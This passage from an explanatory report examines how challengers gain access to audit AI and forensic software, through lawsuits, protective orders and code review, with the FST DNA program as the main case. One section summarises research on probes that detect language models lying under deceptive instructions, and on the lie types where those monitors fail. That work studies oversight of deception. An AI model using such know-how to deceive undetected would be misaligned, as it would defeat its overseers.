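These results all depend partly on how the researchers planted the flaws. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used medical models with planted biases and found that black-box audits succeeded much more often on models that put their bias into words (correlation of 0.79). Real flaws may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

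### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues separately varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. The auditor was a *probe*, a small neural network they trained to recognize a flaw from the information they gave it. A probe has no stake in the result, so motive can't explain any difference in performance. They ran each combination of resources 64 times.

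They measured computing power by the size of the probe. This leaves out other costs, such as the computing credits that the Hugging Face investigators needed.

**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average results, using 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes). Larger probes reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 points, while seeing the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone.

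**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different case. For example, if an auditor submits an application that the system would reject, the developer could return the "accept" that belongs to a similar application, and the auditor couldn't tell from the answer alone that it had been switched.

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes with access to only the accept-or-reject decision stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the underlying score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. Access to the classifier's last internal layer added another 0.06, and access to its first layer, which stays closest to the original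 input, added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but larger probes rarely helped.

In the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four language models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models judged simple statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. This table shows the average AUROC for the largest probe.

| Transcripts for training the probe | Reply text | Text and word probabilities | Adding one internal layer | Adding six internal layers |
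| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Performance was about the same with 1,000 transcripts that included word probabilities as with 3,000 that didn't (0.87 against 0.86), so adding the probabilities helped about as much as tripling the number of transcripts. Access to the first internal layer helped far more, since 100 transcripts with it gave slightly better results than 3,000 without it. Access beyond that layer added little.

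How well extra transcripts made up for less access varied by model. On Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored about the same as 100 with one internal layer (0.86 against 0.85). On Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored only 0.88, against 0.98 with an internal layer. A rule that sets one level of access for every audit would therefore give testers more access than they need to some models and too little to others. Goyal and colleagues suggest specifying access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit.

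Good performance also depended on knowing what kind of lie to expect. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on new types. In one new type, a model changed its usual answer when the user announced a harmful purpose. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on this type. For some types of lie, more access made performance worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

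The first two tasks used tiny classifiers and artificial data, so the exact trade-offs probably won't hold for commercial systems. A better-designed probe might also do more with the same resources.

### The hostile outsider and the friendly insider

A hostile tester with black-box access can be nearly as effective as an invited auditor at finding a gap between groups, as long as the tester can afford enough queries, so a grant for more testing might help more than access to the model's internals.

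When testers are looking for a lie or a hidden goal, extra effort does little to make up for limited access. On Qwen, an outsider would need more than thirty times as much data as an insider even to match the insider's weakest result, and might never match it.

Manipulated answers are an exception, because outsiders have an advantage that the experiment did not include. A developer knows which queries come from an official auditor and can manipulate the answers, but a challenger who uses the product as an ordinary customer is harder to single out. An invited auditor could also buy the same service anonymously and compare its answers with those given during the official audit.

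A friendly insider has an advantage only when looking for the right thing. The probes were bad at detecting unfamiliar lies even with full access, and the agents in AuditBench often ignored useful tools or misread their results.

Challengers may not need a model's weights to become much more effective. Access to word probabilities and the ability to prompt the model with raw text would help, provided the challengers can automate the search. Developers have reasons to be careful even with this access, since Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use ordinary queries to copy a model's abilities or extract its training data.

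## How challengers obtain protected access

The researchers gave the testers in those experiments their access, but a challenger usually has to get it from a developer who would rather refuse. A lawsuit is the strongest tool for doing so.

### From the request to the sealed report

In a US civil case, the challenger starts discovery by asking for specific material, such as source code, training data or records of past decisions. In federal court, the material has to be relevant, and producing it must not cost more than the needs of the case justify. If the developer objects, a judge can order disclosure, refuse it, narrow the request or divide discovery into phases.

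A narrow first phase of discovery can leave a challenger with very little evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a suit by two Black homeowners who accuse State Farm, a US insurer, of scrutinizing Black customers' claims more closely. The first phase covered only which software tools State Farm used. It produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that State Farm used nearly two dozen tools, but it did not include data on individual claims or show whether anyone had tested the tools for racial bias. State Farm then wanted the judge to decide, on that record alone, whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of a group. The judge refused and let discovery continue.

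When a judge orders a developer to disclose secrets, a protective order normally sets the terms. It limits the material to certain people, typically the challenger's lawyers and a few outside experts, who may use it only for the case. They may have to read the most sensitive files in a secure room or in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment that the developer sets up. The expert then writes a report, and the developer's lawyers question the expert about it. Passages that reveal secrets go to the court under seal, so the judge can read them but the public can't. As a result, a challenger who finds a flaw may be unable to warn anyone else about it, even after winning the case.

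Challengers may also get the wrong kind of access. Teachers in Houston sued over software that rated them by their students' test scores, and their expert saw part of the source code under a protective order. The expert still could not reproduce the ratings, because each teacher's score depended on the data for every other teacher. The judge declined to order the vendor to disclose more, reasoning that if secret software makes a policy unfair, the remedy is to end the policy rather than disclose the secrets. The school district settled by agreeing not to fire teachers over scores they could not verify, which gave the teachers most of what they wanted but left open whether the scores were right.

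### Needing evidence to get evidence

A challenger who asks for evidence has to show why it is necessary, which is hard to do without having seen it. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof," where a company controls the evidence and can demand a justification that the challenger can't give without it.

Judges have ruled differently on whether defendants may see the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program whose validation studies mostly came from its own maker. In the *Chubbs* case of 2015, a California appeals court overturned an order to give the defense the code. The defense expert had described the program's method in a written statement, and the court held that her understanding, along with the published articles and patents, undercut her claim that she needed the code. An expert who knew nothing about the method would presumably have failed too, because she could not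 have said what to look for.

A program can contain mistakes even if the method it implements is sound. A New Jersey appeals court accepted this argument in the 2021 *Pickett* case. The prosecution relied on more than 30 validation studies, but *New Jersey appellate court holds defendant entitled to source code*, in Criminal Legal News, reports that none of them was conducted with access to the source code. The version of the program used on Pickett's evidence was also newer than every study cited. Eighteen earlier courts had refused access to the code, but the New Jersey judges gave those rulings little weight and called them a "house of cards" because each had relied on the same evidence from the developer.

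Pickett's lawyers got around the circular problem by citing reports that reviewers had found errors in the source code of comparable DNA programs after courts forced its release. The prosecution asked the court to reconsider. According to a summary by Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, the prosecution argued that testing, not reading the code, had exposed the problems in the other programs. The group behind STRmix, one of those programs, also published a list of what it considered errors in the ruling (STRmix, 2021). If the prosecution was right, a working copy of TrueAllele might have been more useful to the defense than the code.

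Cybergenetics had offered to let the defense's expert read the code, but only at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with no electronic devices and only handwritten notes. The proposed agreement also required $3 million of insurance and set an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The judges thought nobody could carry out a meaningful review under these conditions. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," they wrote in the opinion published by New Jersey Courts, and they ordered the code released under a protective order. The two sides then disputed the terms of that order.

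*Pickett* is unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 disputes over access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. The legal standard for scientific evidence made little apparent difference. State courts refused in 12 of 13 cases under the *Frye* standard, which asks whether the relevant scientists generally accept a method. Courts applying the *Daubert* standard refused in three of four cases, although that standard also considers whether anyone can test the method and how often it errs.

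Later courts cited earlier ones, so the 24 judgments were not independent, and a weak early ruling could have influenced many others. The three orders for disclosure are among the more recent decisions, and all followed arguments about errors that reviewers had found in similar software. Access may therefore become easier to win as more reviews uncover errors. It would be hardest to win for a new kind of AI system, since nobody has yet reviewed anything like it.

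### Secrecy, privacy and burden

Developers have good reasons to resist some requests. A rival could exploit leaked source code, records of an AI system's decisions contain other people's private information, and searching huge datasets costs money. Judges have trouble telling when these reasons are genuine, because the developer usually knows far more about the system than they do.

The New Jersey court said that trade-secret law protects a company from its competitors and was never meant to keep evidence from a criminal defendant. In civil cases, companies can also claim legal privilege to withhold information. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, after employers using it rejected him more than 100 times. Workday withheld its internal audits as privileged because its lawyers had directed them. It also said it had no evaluation data for one tool, which it described as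 "an algorithm, not a model". Mobley's lawyers pointed to a company fact sheet that mentioned statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted Workday's statement. Cen and colleagues warn that such rulings give companies a reason not to test for bias.

Mobley's lawyers also wanted data on the people who had applied for these jobs. Workday stores the data but said it belonged to the employers, who sent the lawyers back to Workday. Anonymized records can ease privacy concerns, but Zaccour and colleagues' simulations suggest they can also make an audit much less accurate.

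The burden of producing records was also disputed in Michigan, where people sued over software that had falsely accused them of unemployment fraud. The state agency proposed to produce its records by opening each screen, printing it and scanning the page. The lawyers seeking them replied that a single database query could export them. The judge would not decide who was right without hearing from both sides' IT staff, but held that the agency had the main responsibility for proposing how to search its data because it knew that data.

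The claimants in that lawsuit later lost their technical expert because they had not followed the rules for disclosing expert testimony. The only systematic measurement of the software's errors came from Michigan's auditor general, who reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve actual fraud. The auditor general was a neutral official with full access, and no claimant could have made that measurement. But only another lawsuit got the state to agree to suspend automated fraud findings and reexamine old ones.

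### A test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for disputes over access.

1. **Unequal access.** The judge compares what each side has, including models, data, documents, usage logs, computing power, tools and expertise. The request fails if the challenger could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.
2. **Benefit and risk.** The judge works out the least access that would let the challenger reproduce the problem they are suing over. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the ratio for that minimum.
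3. **Alternatives.** The developer can offer something less risky, such as a sandbox or a sample of its data, if it would serve the challenger equally well.

The benefit of access is measured by what the challenger would have to spend to get equivalent access another way, and the risk by the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rejected applicant is suing over hiring software. The minimum access is permission to run test applications through the software. Replicating that access would cost her $2 million, while granting it carries a 1% chance of costing the developer $20 million, or $200,000 on average, so the ratio of benefit to risk is 10.

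She would rather have the source code. It is worth $3 million to her, but there is a 3% chance that it leaks and costs the developer $50 million, for an average loss of $1.5 million. The ratio is only 2, so the request fails. If asking to read the code in a secure room lowers the chance of a leak to 0.4%, the average loss falls to $200,000 and the ratio rises to 15. The developer's alternatives are considered only after a request has passed the second step, so a challenger would do well to include safeguards from the start.

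The test reduces the circular problem by guaranteeing the challenger some access whenever the request passes the first step. But passing that step still depends on whether the developer's evidence could prove the claim, which may be impossible to know before anyone has examined it. The developer is also likely to supply the risk estimates.

As one permitted alternative, the developer can disclose nothing and let the court draw an unfavorable conclusion, as the arbitrator does in Shin's model.

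### The New York Times against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained AI models on its articles without permission. OpenAI had declined to disclose its training data, citing commercial reasons. The newspaper therefore began with black-box access, prompting the models with parts of its articles and filing examples of the text they reproduced.

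Once discovery began, OpenAI let lawyers for the Times and the Daily News search its training data in a sandbox, on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software). On November 14, 2024, after more than 150 hours of work, the publishers lost the programs and search results stored on one of the machines. They said OpenAI's engineers had erased them, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the sandbox. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the file names or folder structure, so the publishers could not rely on it to trace where their articles had gone.

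The publishers also asked OpenAI to admit or deny a list of statements, nearly 500 million by the company's count. OpenAI called the request unreasonable. The two sides eventually agreed to search for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles, although the publishers noted that this would miss paraphrased text.

A second dispute concerned ChatGPT's conversation logs, which could show how often the chatbot reproduces news articles for real users. In November 2024, the publishers learned that OpenAI had not been preserving all of these logs. In May 2025, a judge ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise delete, including those users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy, and Sam Altman called for a legal "AI privilege" for conversations with chatbots. The company lost its challenge to the order, but the two sides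 later agreed to end the general duty to preserve conversations as of September 26, 2025. In December 2025, two years after the Times had sued, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized conversations.

On July 9, 2026, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to penalize OpenAI for withholding evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their two main accusations, that OpenAI deleted ChatGPT logs and that for two years it concealed tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for the publishers' work. If the second accusation is true, the publishers spent 150 hours looking for material that OpenAI could have found for them.

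The motion relies on testimony from an OpenAI employee, most of which is blacked out in the public version, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*. Outsiders therefore can't judge how strong the accusations are. Both that article and O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) report that OpenAI did not immediately comment on the motion. The company had previously denied wrongdoing.

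OpenAI answered the copyright claims themselves more fully on October 23, when it opposed the publishers' request to decide part of the case without a trial. The full brief is under seal, but PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes the public version. OpenAI argues that training on the articles was lawful because it put them to a new use. The company also says that it tried to filter out the publishers' websites and did not bypass paywalls. Its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in a sample of 20 million conversations, and it says that the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling in early November, with 10.8 million works at stake.

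A rate of 24 in 20 million is about one conversation in 833,000, so an outsider who read 10,000 random conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing a case. The Times found examples without special access because it knew which articles to try, but it needed the logs to learn how often the copying happens in ordinary use. On OpenAI's figures, access to the logs mostly helped OpenAI.

Much can depend on a challenger's persistence, as it did when authors sued Meta over its training data. They learned of an internal database through a link in a document Meta had handed over. Meta had never searched the database, which showed that the company had approved acquiring data from websites that the US government lists as piracy markets. By then the judge had ruled for Meta on the main copyright claim.

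### Success with and without evidence

These cases suggest that access matters a great deal, and the raw numbers in *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) appear to confirm it. Stewart collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, including lawsuits and regulators' investigations. Among the resolved cases, challengers with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without it in 1 of 11. Success meant a favorable judgment, order or official finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

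Stewart warns against concluding that access caused challengers to succeed. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and challengers may drop a case when the evidence shows nothing wrong. Judges may also grant access more readily when a claim already looks strong.

If judges grant access mostly in strong cases, challengers with access could win far more often than those without it, even if access has no effect. Suppose challengers win 90% of 100 strong cases and 10% of 100 weak ones, with or without access. If judges grant access in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, challengers win 82 of the 100 cases with access and 18 of the 100 without it.

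The way Stewart classified the cases adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims were general. Challengers with a good case were therefore more likely to be counted as having access.

Stewart also did all the coding alone. On returning to 50 of the cases after two weeks, Stewart gave 47 the same rating for access, which shows consistency but not that another person would agree. Another person might disagree about *Gonzalez v. Google*, a suit over YouTube's recommendations. Stewart lists it as a case with full access that failed because US law shields online platforms from liability for what users post, but Cen and colleagues cite a commentator who noted that the only factual submission in the case about how the algorithm worked was a screenshot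 of search results. Stewart also describes a case against LinkedIn in the text as having had access, but records it in the list of cases as having had none.

A few such changes could matter, because only 11 of the cases without access had ended. Another 17 were still pending, as were 31 of the cases with access. If challengers won all 17 and lost all 31, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That outcome is very unlikely, but the final gap may well be smaller than the current one.

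### A right to test the decision

Under Stewart's proposal, people affected by an automated decision would have 30 days to request a test, without suing. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case and see how the score changed, but would not see the system's code or training data. The company would have to run the tests on the version of the system that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favor the challenger.

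In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives a 58-year-old engineer named Maria a score of 0.42, below the passing score of 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and scores 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. This largely avoids the circular problem, since an unfavorable decision is enough to justify the test.

It would also produce false alarms. Suppose a harmless change, such as reformatting a date, has a 2% chance of shifting the score enough to count as grounds for appeal. Someone who tried 50 such changes would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98^50). Requiring the same effect to appear in several related tests would help, and Stewart suggests something similar for claims about patterns of discrimination.

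A company could also cheat by treating test cases differently from real ones. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators and penalties modeled on those for rigged car emissions tests. For fraud detection and national security, where direct testing could help people evade the system, licensed representatives would test it on behalf of the people affected.

### Advocates with standing access

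Protected access through a representative already exists outside AI. Britain introduced *special advocates* under a 1997 law, for deportation cases that rely on secret intelligence. These security-cleared lawyers see the evidence and argue for the person it concerns. Once they have seen it, they can't discuss the case with that person without permission.

Special advocates have sometimes exposed serious errors. In 2006, one who happened to be working on two cases noticed that the government had given contradictory accounts of who had used a particular false passport. The inconsistency might have gone unnoticed if different lawyers had handled the cases. But special advocates are also among the system's strongest critics. In 2011, more than 50 of them told the government that these secret procedures were inherently unfair, partly because special advocates could not take instructions on the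 secret evidence and had no practical way to call witnesses.

In the terms of Block and colleagues' experiment, the accused often has the clue and the advocate has the evidence, but the rules keep them from combining the two. The European Court of Human Rights recognized this weakness in 2009, when it ruled that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate useful instructions. A cleared expert who examined an AI model for affected people would have the same difficulty unless allowed to go back to them with questions.

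Consumer advocates in US utility regulation work under much less secrecy. Most states fund an office that represents households when an electricity or gas company asks to raise its prices. The office can demand the company's records, read confidential ones under a protective order and hire experts to dispute the company's figures before the regulator. Its staff handle many such cases, so they know what to ask for, unlike most people bringing a single lawsuit.

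The economist Stephen Littlechild, formerly Britain's electricity regulator, studied Florida's advocate and found that its settlements with utilities accounted for most of the value of the price cuts that followed earnings reviews. This is encouraging, but a price cut doesn't prove that the advocate found a real flaw. A utility may accept a cut to end a dispute, and a settlement can leave the utility's figures untested.

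The advocate also has leverage that most challengers to AI systems lack. A utility can't raise its prices until it has justified the increase to the regulator, so withholding records can hurt its case. A developer that can release a model without anyone's approval doesn't face that pressure.

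## Defense counsel and forensic software

Public defenders, like utility advocates, repeatedly encounter the same systems. Their best-documented software review was of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a DNA program that New York City's crime lab developed and used in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017.

### What the software calculates

A swab from a gun often picks up DNA from several people. The lab looks at a set of positions in the genome, called *loci* (15 of them for FST), and records which variants, or *alleles*, are present at each one. Everybody inherits two alleles per locus, one from each parent, but in a mixture the lab often can't tell which alleles belong to the same person. A small or old sample may also have lost some alleles or picked up stray ones.

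The software compares two explanations of the sample. Under the prosecution's hypothesis, Hp, the suspect is one of the contributors. Under the defense's, Hd, an unrelated stranger takes the suspect's place. The result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(evidence | Hp) / Pr(evidence | Hd)

A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect and a ratio below 1 counts in the suspect's favor.

Suppose a two-person mixture shows four alleles at one locus, with population frequencies of 35%, 35%, 15% and 13%. The suspect has the two common ones. If he contributed, the other person must have the two rarer ones, and the probability of that is 2 × 0.15 × 0.13 = 0.039. If two strangers left the DNA, they must have all four alleles between them, and the probability of that is 24 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.15 × 0.13 = 0.057. The ratio is 0.039 / 0.057, or about 0.68, so this locus slightly favors the suspect even though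 both of his alleles are in the mixture. For a suspect with the two rarer alleles, the ratio would be about 4.3.

The program multiplies the ratios for all the loci. If the first suspect's other 14 loci multiply to 1,200, this one brings the total down to about 816. New York's lab described ratios from 100 to 1,000 as "strong" support for the prosecution's hypothesis and anything higher as "very strong", so leaving out this one locus would change what the jury heard. (FST's real formulas also allow for lost and stray alleles.)

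The ratio is easy to misread. In December 2013, a group of men beat a student named Taj Patterson in Brooklyn, and six days later the police found one of his sneakers on a roof. FST gave a ratio of 133 for Mayer Herskovic, meaning that the DNA evidence from the sneaker was 133 times more probable if he had contributed to it than if a stranger had. Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*, a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, misreports this as the DNA being 133 times more likely than not to be his. If Herskovic had been one of 10,000 equally likely suspects, a ratio of 133 would have raised the probability that the DNA was his to only about 1.3%.

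No other physical evidence linked Herskovic to the attack, and no witness identified him at trial. A judge convicted him anyway and sentenced him to four years. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2018.

A Queens prosecutor called FST "devastating in court", and defense lawyers told the reporters that people facing unfavorable results usually pleaded guilty rather than go to trial. An error in the software could therefore affect a case without any judge or jury examining the evidence.

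### The approvals FST had passed

The lab tested FST on 439 mixtures of DNA from two or three known people, and a panel of scientists advising the New York State Commission on Forensic Science voted to approve it in 2010. Outside agencies also audited the lab every year. According to The Columbian's *Once-hailed DNA testing techniques now under fire*, the lab later answered critics by pointing out that the state's experts had "intensively reviewed and approved" its methods.

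The lab began using FST on real cases in April 2011 and took it offline almost immediately because of a problem with its math. Programmers rewrote part of the code, the lab ran what it called a performance check, and casework resumed by July. The lab did not repeat the full validation study or tell the commission about the change.

The commission needed a reason to review the software again, or a rule requiring the lab to report changes, to catch this change. A more careful review of the original version could not have revealed it.

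### What lawyers found without the code

From 2012 to 2014, the Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants in New York, challenged FST in a long hearing before Judge Mark Dwyer in Brooklyn. The defense's experts could not see the code, but after litigation the lab had agreed to hand over the data from its validation study. It supplied the data on paper, so the defense had to scan and partly transcribe them. A former lab official, who had retired early partly because of the stress of signing FST reports, helped the lawyers interpret the figures.

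The experts criticized FST for estimating how much information a sample had lost from the total quantity of DNA, a measurement that its inventors conceded could be off by 30%. They also pointed out that the lab had tested FST on clean samples, unlike those from most crime scenes, and had used just three people to estimate probabilities for Asians. Ranajit Chakraborty, who had voted to approve FST when he was on the state's panel, testified that he would now vote against it.

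Dwyer excluded the evidence, but almost every other New York judge who considered FST admitted it. Dwyer returned to the subject in *People v. Thompson* (2019), after moving to a court in Manhattan. By then the lab had replaced FST with STRmix, a commercial program, and had reanalyzed samples from two of the defendants. FST had given one of them a ratio of 52.4 million, assuming three contributors. With STRmix, the analyst concluded that there were four, more than the lab could assess. For the other defendant, the count rose from two contributors to three, and the ratio became even more incriminating by many orders of magnitude.

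These reversals show how much an FST result could depend on an analyst's estimate of the number of contributors, though not which program was right. Jurors never learned how reliable that estimate was. Defense experts had raised the problem without seeing any of the code.

### What the code revealed

In 2015, police found two guns in a Bronx apartment and arrested Kevin Johnson, who was staying there. FST gave likelihood ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. Johnson's lawyers asked for FST's source code, and in June 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge, became the first judge to order its release to a defense team. Her protective order barred the team from sharing it.

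Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a private forensics firm in Ohio, reviewed the code for the defense. He found that FST sometimes discarded data without notifying the user. The function responsible, CheckFrequencyForRemoval, added up the frequencies of the observed alleles at each locus. If the total reached 97% in any of the four racial or ethnic groups that FST used, the program left that locus out for all four.

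The four alleles in the earlier example add up to 98%, so the function would have dropped a locus like that one. The total should never exceed 100%, but it sometimes did, and the function seems to have been a workaround. Neither the lab's published descriptions of FST nor its sworn testimony mentioned the function.

A tester with a working copy of FST could have found the problem by changing a suspect's alleles at one of these loci and seeing that the result stayed the same. But the tester would have had to think of this test, whereas a person reading the code could see the rule written out.

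Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before a hearing on whether to admit it. Johnson nevertheless pleaded guilty in May 2017 and received a 28-month sentence, almost all of which he had already served. Because of the withdrawal, no judge ruled on Adams's findings.

A protective order kept the finding secret until October 2017, when Caproni lifted it at ProPublica's request, which the lab did not oppose. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* describes the ruling. ProPublica then published the code, which let other defendants find out whether the function had affected them, provided they had somebody who could run the software.

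### How much difference the function made

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (*The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, 2019) used the published code to run FST on the lab's own 439 mixtures with the function on and off. They found that the function dropped data from 104 of them, or 23.7%.

They first made 1,245 comparisons between the mixtures and their actual contributors. The verbal label, such as "strong" or "very strong", changed in 36 of them. Three results that had correctly included a contributor became wrong exclusions, and one changed the other way.

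To test the effect on innocent people, they compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it. FST calculates four ratios for each comparison, one per racial or ethnic group, and the function skewed results toward including these people across all four. They also report that FST wrongly included 0.08% of them, against 0.03% in the lab's original study.

That last comparison is misleading because the two rates come from different sets of mixtures. The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison using the lowest of the four ratios, which is the ratio the lab reported in court.

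| 28,000 comparisons with non-contributors | Function off | Function on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly included (ratio above 1) | 23 | 23 |
| Wrongly included with at least "moderate" support | 5 | 9 |

The total number of wrong inclusions did not change, but they involved some different people. Matthews and colleagues count five results that became wrong inclusions when the function was on, and a similar number that stopped being wrong inclusions. More of the wrong inclusions also carried a stronger label. Over the whole appendix table, however, 73 labels moved toward excluding the innocent person and 43 toward including them.

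*Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool* reports similar results. The researchers built a near copy of FST and simulated three-person mixtures. On average, dropping a locus helped the suspect if the locus showed six alleles and hurt the suspect if it showed five. Dropping a locus usually helped suspects with rare alleles and often hurt those with common ones, as in the two-person example above.

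The function therefore seems to have made FST less accurate in both directions, with no large overall bias against defendants. A defendant whose result moved the wrong way could still be worse off, and had no way of knowing it. Matthews and colleagues also had a stake, since their co-authors include Adams and two defense lawyers. But they published the figures that weaken their headline, and they say they found no evidence that the lab meant to disadvantage the defense.

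The lab maintained that FST was reliable and called Adams's criticisms stylistic. Eugene Lien, a lab official, said in a 2017 affidavit that the lab did not have to report the change because it "did not affect the methodology of the program". The lab's general counsel added that redactions in the expert affidavits had led critics to misunderstand the code. The test results give some support to the claim that the effect was usually small, but the lab should still have told the commission and defense lawyers about the change, because it removed data from almost a quarter of the lab's own test mixtures.

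### What happened to the convictions

In *People v Williams* (2020), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that a trial judge should not have admitted FST evidence without a hearing on whether scientists accepted it. The lab was FST's sole developer and user, which the court called "an invitation to bias". The court considered only what was known when the trial judge made the decision, so its ruling rested on the lack of outside scrutiny, not on the hidden function.

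The defendant's murder conviction stood because eyewitnesses, video footage and his former girlfriend's testimony also implicated him. But soon afterwards, in *People v. Pelt*, the appeals court cited the new precedent, reversed a conviction for gun possession and ordered a new trial.

These rulings help people who went to trial and objected to FST at the time. They offer much less to the larger number who pleaded guilty, whose cases are hard to reopen and who would also have to show that they would have acted differently without the DNA result.

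### Reviews of other software

Defense reviews of other programs have had more mixed results. In *State v. Chun*, 20 New Jersey drivers challenged the Alcotest, a machine that estimates blood alcohol from breath. The defendants and the manufacturer, Draeger, each had a software firm examine the source code over several months in 2007. The defendants' firm complained that the code was badly written and fell short of industry standards.

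The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that a breath-testing machine was reliable enough to use, with some corrections. The most important error in the code was that the program could mishandle a driver's third breath sample, and the court ordered a fix. The court also lowered the amount of breath required from women over 60 because many could not supply the standard amount, a problem revealed by evidence about lungs rather than by the code.

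Ten years later, the same court threw out more than 20,000 Alcotest results because a police sergeant had skipped a step when calibrating the machines. The code review could not have revealed this omission, which affected far more people than the software error.

A similar dispute in Minnesota helped the defense even less. Drivers won access to the source code of another breath-testing machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, in litigation that delayed thousands of cases. In 2012 the state's supreme court upheld a finding that faults in the code did not undermine the machine's alcohol readings. The one exception was the message that a driver had not blown hard enough, which prosecutors could no longer rely on without other evidence.

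The public knows more about the fights over access to TrueAllele, the DNA program at issue in *Pickett*, than about what reviews of its code have found. Abebe and colleagues report that in one case it took a coalition of lawyers from across the country to win reasonable terms for reading the code, an effort most defendants could not have managed. They give no findings from the review. When a protective order covers a review, outsiders can't tell whether the experts found nothing or found something they may not discuss. Courts have continued to accept the program. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals upheld a judge's decision to admit TrueAllele results after a hearing.

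STRmix's developers let defense experts inspect its code under a confidentiality agreement, but those inspections did not uncover its best-known problems. Coding errors affected dozens of cases in Queensland, Australia. In 2016, a defense team led by a Legal Aid Society lawyer persuaded a New York judge to exclude STRmix evidence from the murder trial of Oral Hillary, who was later acquitted. STRmix had linked Hillary to a sample on which TrueAllele was inconclusive. The judge excluded the result because the local crime lab had not done its own validation of STRmix, so the ruling did not establish that the result was wrong.

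Cybercheck's Canadian maker says that it searches public data on the internet to work out whether a suspect's devices were near a crime scene. A judge in Ohio excluded its results after the founder refused to disclose how it worked, and a judge in New York excluded them because prosecutors had not shown that the tool was reliable. The defense won in both cases without reviewing the software, so the rulings don't show what a review would have found.

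Challengers had the most success keeping evidence out of court in the Hillary and Cybercheck cases, where nobody verified a flaw in the software. FST and the Alcotest are the clearest examples of challengers finding real flaws, and in both cases the experts had the source code. The errors they found seem to have changed the outcome for only a small share of the people tested.

### Robust adversarial testing

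Reading code can show that a program departs from its description, but it rarely shows how often the program is wrong. Adams found the hidden function by reading the code, and Matthews and colleagues needed thousands of test runs to measure its effect. Abebe and colleagues propose a testing procedure called *robust adversarial testing*, in which the defense chooses test cases that resemble its own case and looks for the conditions under which the program performs worst.

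Forensic software can be accurate on average and still fail on a particular kind of case. If a DNA program is right about 99% of mixtures and always wrong about the other 1%, its overall accuracy does not help a defendant whose sample belongs to that 1%.

Formally, let A be the program and let Q be a distribution of test cases, such as two-person mixtures with about 100 picograms of DNA. (A picogram is a trillionth of a gram.) A function check(A, Q) returns Pass if the program performs acceptably on Q and Fail if it does not. The defense picks a family F of such distributions. The definition is then:

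A passes (F, check)-robust adversarial testing if check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F.

One failure is enough, so the program's worst result decides the matter.

The defense first assembles all the available test cases with known answers, mostly from validation studies. It then picks features of its own case, such as the number of contributors or the quantity of DNA, and selects the test cases that match on one or more of them. Finally, it chooses a performance measure and a passing mark, ideally with guidance from scientists in the field.

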